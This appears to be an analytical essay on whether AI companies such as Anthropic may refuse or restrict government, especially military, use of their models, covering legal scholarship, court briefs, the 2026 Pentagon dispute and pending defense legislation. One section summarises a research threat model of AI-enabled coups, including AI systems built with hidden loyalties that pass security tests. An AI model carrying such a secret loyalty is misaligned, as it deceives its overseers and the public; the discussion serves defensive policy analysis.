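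Companies can do this work without being especially public-spirited. A cybersecurity firm wants accurate intelligence because bad intelligence harms its clients, and it wants its dealings with the government to be legal because they may become public. It can also question officials without revealing their secrets. Deeks cites Representative Adam Schiff, who said as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee that he first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative discussed them at a conference.

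But companies have reasons to keep quiet. The government may warn cooperative companies of threats early, and some company officials came from the intelligence agencies and may trust their former colleagues too much. The check lasts only as long as the executive needs the company, as Deeks also notes, whereas Congress and the courts keep their constitutional powers whether or not the executive finds them useful.

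Anthropic's response to the export controls in June 2026 fits Deeks's account well, because its announcement allowed members of Congress to question the order. The Pentagon dispute confirms her warning about need, since Anthropic can no longer question anything the department does with a classified model. In the cryptography case, the companies knew things the NSA did not. Deeks thought this kind of expertise would make them useful surrogates, but they and the officials kept their discussions secret for months.

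Deeks was too optimistic in citing Google's departure from Maven as a sign that contractors might be growing more willing to challenge military work. Google has since accepted classified work under terms that reportedly deny it any veto. The administration has also pressured the states, another of her surrogates, by threatening their funding over AI laws.

### Michaels's informal partnerships

Jon Michaels, of the UCLA School of Law, came to almost the opposite conclusion in *All the President's Spies*, a 2008 article on intelligence gathering after the September 11 attacks. He found that the executive often obtained companies' help through informal understandings, without warrants or other formal orders. This sometimes let officials avoid the law itself. It also let them avoid oversight, because judges had no warrant requests to review and Congress might never hear of an arrangement that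 produced no paperwork. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had called the same pattern a "handshake" in a 2006 blog post signed JB, *The Public Private "Handshake" and the National Surveillance State*.

The telephone program is the clearest historical example, and several of the 2026 cases resemble it. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the NSA asked three companies to pause their cryptography research. Neither request came with a public order that a company could challenge, and the administration did not have to justify either one to a court. But the telephone companies gave the government access to their customers' communications, while the AI companies delayed a product and stopped some of their own research. There were good reasons for caution in both cases, but only the companies and the officials could judge whether those reasons were good enough.

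*The (Willingly) Fettered Executive* (Michaels 2011) examines cases where the executive gave up control over national security work on its own initiative. For example, the executive created In-Q-Tel, a private venture capital firm, to develop technology for the CIA, although the agency could already fund such work as it liked. Trump's executive order of June 2026 on early access to models looked like similar self-restraint, until the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic ten days later.

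The same company can fit more than one of these accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused a written contract term and accepted the loss of its military business. By October, according to Reuters' sources, it had paused its cryptography research after a private request from the NSA. Anthropic may simply have agreed with the NSA about the danger. But it also had no written term to reject or decision to challenge in court, as it had in its dispute with the Pentagon.

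## Whether a company should be able to refuse an elected government

People who argue about whether a company may refuse the government often have different acts in mind:

- Declining to sell: the company turns down a contract or lets one end, as Google did when it left the drone swarm contest.
- Restricting use after sale: the customer has the product but has agreed not to use it for certain purposes, as the Pentagon had with Claude.
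- Disabling a system in use: the company shuts off or weakens a product that the customer already relies on.

Soldiers may die if a model stops in the middle of a military operation. If a company instead refuses to sell the model, the agency can look for another one before it starts work. If the company sells it with a restriction, the agency knows about the restriction in advance, although the two sides may later disagree about what it covers.

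Anthropic had no way to switch off a model that the Pentagon had deployed. It did shut off two working models in June 2026, but only because of the Commerce Department's export controls.

Some cases are harder to classify. If OpenAI's filters block a request on a classified network, OpenAI is enforcing a restriction, but the officer who made the request sees a system that has stopped working. A company that withholds its next model is declining to sell, but its current system will slowly become less useful to a customer that depends on regular updates.

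### Leaving military decisions to elected leaders

In a February 27 post that TechNet quotes, President Trump put this view most bluntly, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The Constitution does not require the military to use Claude, so his real complaint was about who decides how the military uses it. Hegseth and Michael made the same complaint when they objected to a supplier's veto.

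The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the legal case for government authority. O'Neill (2026) wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, "In matters of national defense, operational control can't rest with a private permission structure." According to Thayer, a company may decline the military's business, but it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, Anthropic's mistake was to sell Claude with conditions.

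Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, started from Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), he wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". In his view, either Anthropic would accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. In *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, Thompson called Anthropic's concerns "legitimate" but its position "intolerable".

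Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* objects that Thompson's argument treats the government's power to make a company obey as a right to do so. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson said that he was describing how power works and did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct.

His argument was only partly right as a description. The administration did try to do Anthropic severe damage, but by December 2026 Anthropic had neither accepted the Pentagon's term nor collapsed, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials also did not treat AI like nuclear weapons. They punished one company and bought from its competitors. If they had believed the comparison, they would have had reason to take control of every developer, as Congress took control of atomic energy in 1946.

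AFPI's argument is harder to answer because it depends on accountability instead of force. Its main weakness is the word "lawful". Where Congress has not legislated, a use is lawful in practice if the executive's own lawyers approve it, so the elected legislature may never have considered it. AFPI can reply that voters can remove a president, while nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive. It can also reply that courts can still rule on what officials do. Thayer agreed with Judge Lin that national security cannot become "a phrase that ends judicial review".

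But voters and judges can correct only what they know about. The free speech organization FIRE (2026) pointed out in a court brief that a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had found it difficult to get full accounts of surveillance programs. AFPI's argument is therefore stronger for a decision to bomb another country, which the public will hear about, than for a search of Americans' data on a classified network.

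### Allowing refusal but not punishment

Most of the groups that supported Anthropic in court based their position on ordinary buying and selling. They argued that a company may set its terms, and that a government that dislikes them may buy from somebody else but may not use its other powers to hurt the company.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which promotes free markets, wrote that a government buying a product must consider the "ethical boundaries" a supplier might place on its use. It conceded that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract, but objected to the government cutting the company off from work unrelated to those boundaries.

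The foundation based this distinction on a 2013 Supreme Court decision. The government had required groups receiving federal money for AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court ruled that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use that money to control what recipients say outside the program. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon may insist on a model without restrictions for its own analysts but may not make Anthropic's sales to a health department depend on the company's opinions about surveillance.

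TechNet and three other trade associations made a more practical argument. For over thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, normally on commercial terms, and a usage policy is one of those terms. To ban a company from federal contracts, an agency has to give it notice of the facts and let it respond, and federal rules forbid using a ban as punishment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* accepts that the Pentagon's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect", but stresses that Congress also set procedures for using it.

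FIRE went further in its brief, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups joined. It argued that Claude's safeguards are a form of expression, and that the government therefore cannot make Anthropic remove them, just as it cannot make a newspaper print an article. It also called the end of the Pentagon contract "highly suspect", because officials seemed to be retaliating for the company's speech.

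The newspaper comparison is weak when the government is a customer. If the Army pays a printer to produce a field manual, it can choose the words, and the printer can turn down the job. FIRE's argument about retaliation is much stronger, because Anthropic's public statements were speech whether or not software counts as speech.

Refusing to buy from a company and punishing it can look the same, which is a difficulty for this whole position. A department that doesn't trust a supplier has a reason to keep it out of subcontracts as well as direct contracts, and the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon do so. The groups can answer that an exclusion should go no further than the problem that justifies it. This test works for the extreme measures. A ban on Claude in targeting software is clearly connected to the dispute, but a ban on a defense contractor using Claude to answer its civilian customers'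 emails is not. The test is less helpful for a contractor that uses Claude to write code for the Pentagon, since officials could say that a hidden fault in that code would do harm. Even so, Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

These arguments protect the supplier, but they do little for the people whose data the Pentagon wants to analyze.

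### Refusal as a last barrier

Anthropic defended its restrictions partly as protection for people outside the contract. In his statement of February 26, which FIRE quotes, Amodei wrote that the law had not "caught up with the rapidly growing capabilities of AI". FIRE worried, for example, that officials could ask a model to find social media posts that criticize the government, then use other data to identify the people who had posted anonymously.

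A more alarming version of the argument concerns leaders who break the law. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the government running, and these people can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

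- Open loyalty: a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Secret loyalty: someone in charge of an AI project builds systems that appear to serve the public but will obey that person when the time comes. The systems may pass security tests and go into military use.
- Exclusive access: a small group keeps the best AI for itself and uses its skill at hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design to gain power.

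If AI systems take over work that people could once refuse to do, somebody has to restore the possibility of refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to oversee the companies more closely. For example, a developer could train a military model to refuse an order to arrest members of Congress, and let inspectors check that it does.

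Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why a rule that seems unnecessary under a lawful president might be worth having before an unlawful one takes office. They don't show that Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon's term, because the Pentagon was not planning a coup and the systems they fear are far more capable than the version of Claude it was using.

The obvious objection is that a company may refuse for bad reasons or by mistake. Suppose the government makes 1,010 disputed requests, of which only 10 are unlawful. A company that refuses 9 of the 10 unlawful requests and 5% of the 1,000 lawful ones will refuse 59 requests, and only 9 of those refusals, about 15%, will be right. If unlawful requests are rare, most refusals by even a fairly careful company will block legitimate work.

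Supporters can reply that preventing one coup would justify many delays, and that a narrow rule would lead to fewer mistakes. A company that refused only the clearest abuses might catch only 6 of the 10 unlawful requests but wrongly refuse just 5 lawful ones, so more than half of its refusals would be right. This favors a few definite prohibitions, such as Anthropic's two restrictions, over a general right to judge each operation.

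Anthropic's own promises also limit how far it could act as a final check on executive power. Amodei offered to help arrange "a smooth transition to another provider". That was a responsible promise to make to a lawful government, but keeping it would help a leader who was breaking the law find a more obedient supplier.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that one company's secret loyalties cannot decide the outcome. This would strengthen a company's refusal only if each company's systems controlled a different part of the armed forces. The Pentagon's current suppliers are largely interchangeable, so another could take over from one that refused.

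### Distrust of both sides

The heads of AI companies can also abuse their power. The coup paper names them as possible plotters because they are well placed to build a secret loyalty into a model. Thompson and AFPI stress that nobody elected Amodei. Other critics distrust both the companies and the administration and would rather not depend on either.

Anthropic's plans to go public show how few people might hold the power to refuse. Fortune described the company's October 2026 filing in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce this vote. Their control would end if the number of founders in the holding company stayed below three for 90 days.

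The founders' main rival for control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The trust elects most of the board, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so Amodei is not free to do whatever he likes. But neither the trustees nor the founders answer to the public, and an ordinary shareholder who disagreed with a decision to refuse the government or give in to it could do little except sell.

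In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. The statement does not concern the Pentagon dispute. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may agree on little else.

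The organizers also noted that in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's term, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It could also withdraw its two restrictions if circumstances change. People who rely on those restrictions depend on the opinions of a few executives, who might change their minds or leave.

A defender of company refusals could answer with James Madison's argument in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that ambition must counteract ambition. If neither the president nor the companies' founders deserve full trust, it may be safer if each can obstruct the other. Refusing to help is also a much weaker power than giving orders. Anthropic could stop the Pentagon from using Claude for surveillance but could not decide whom the Pentagon should watch.

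Critics can reply that Madison was describing offices whose powers the Constitution defines and whose holders can be removed. A company may also want contracts, permits or favorable regulation, which give it reasons to cooperate with the executive that a rival branch of government does not have. The two sides could then combine their power. This reply shows that the public should not have to rely on a company's right to refuse, and it makes a good case for outside inspection and for limits that neither side can change alone. It doesn't show that companies should lose that right.

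### Which refusals each view condemns

| View | Declining to sell | Restricting use after sale | Disabling a system in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leaders decide | AFPI accepts it; Thompson expects a government not to tolerate it if AI becomes powerful enough | Condemns it for lawful uses | Condemns it |
| Refusal without punishment | Accepts it | Accepts it if the customer agreed to the terms | Would need a right in the contract |
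| Last barrier | Accepts it | Defends it | Hard to justify except against a grave illegal act, such as a coup |
| Distrust of both sides | Accepts it | Prefers limits set by outsiders | Condemns it if executives decide alone |

The main disagreement is about restrictions after sale. Nobody forced the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's restrictions when it started using Claude, so Anthropic can say that it never sold the model for those two uses. AFPI thinks that once the military depends on the product and can't quickly replace it, a limit that began as a term of sale works more like a veto.

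Both descriptions can be true at different times. When the Pentagon had only Claude on its classified networks, AFPI's worry about dependence was reasonable. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, a restriction on one model is much closer to declining a sale. The government has less reason to object to a supplier's limits when it has better alternatives.

A restriction is also easier to defend than a shutdown because the customer can read it beforehand. A company that wants the right to switch off a military system has to explain who would decide, how quickly, and what would happen to the people relying on it. None of the briefs for Anthropic defends such a right.

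### Writing the limits into law

Congress could settle much of this by deciding which uses to forbid. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and AFPI could not object that unelected executives had written it. Companies could still decline to sell, but they would have less need to make rules for the military.

The most developed proposal is in the Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill, which sets Pentagon policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its text on June 10, 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that most of the language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026),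 in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, say Kelly aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

The committee's text largely supports lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would put into law the Pentagon directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and define it in more detail. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses.

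These rules would help investigators after a mistake because they would create a record of the model's reasons. But Liang's account of the text includes no minimum time for an officer to review the targets a model suggests, so the Pentagon could probably comply while still using AI in a way that Anthropic's restriction was meant to prevent.

The text's firmest limit would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

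Putting the existing rules into law would matter because the executive can change its own directives. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons. Without a statute, the new version could be looser, and a contract that allows "all lawful uses" would allow whatever the new version permits. A statute would also need enforcement, and the committee would give much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

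The text does less about surveillance, where Liang found its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. This is a serious omission, because Anthropic's argument that the law is out of date was strongest for surveillance. The bills to override state AI laws do not fill the gap. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in the Senate's efforts to protect civilians from military AI.

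None of the provisions Liang describes would protect a supplier from retaliation. Congress could provide that protection by amending the supply chain law so that "manipulate" covers only secret or hostile acts. The Pentagon could then still drop a supplier over its terms, but could not label the supplier a danger for stating them openly.

The House passed its defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The bill's provisions on military AI, as the House Armed Services Committee approved them in June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave it more discretion than the Senate text would. The Senate committee reported its bill, S. 4784, on June 15, but the full Senate had not taken it up when the Congressional Research Service recorded the House vote in *FY2027 NDAA*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*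 (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. On October 22, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include strong limits in the final bill.

Congress often finishes the defense bill in December, and the two chambers must agree on one text before it goes to the president. They could keep, weaken or drop the Senate's rules. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January 2027, both bills will expire.

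A statute could also weaken a company's case for refusing. If Congress openly debated an AI surveillance program and authorized it with clear safeguards, Anthropic could no longer say that lawmakers had failed to consider what AI makes possible. It could still decline to sell Claude for the program, but it would be disagreeing with Congress as well as the Pentagon.
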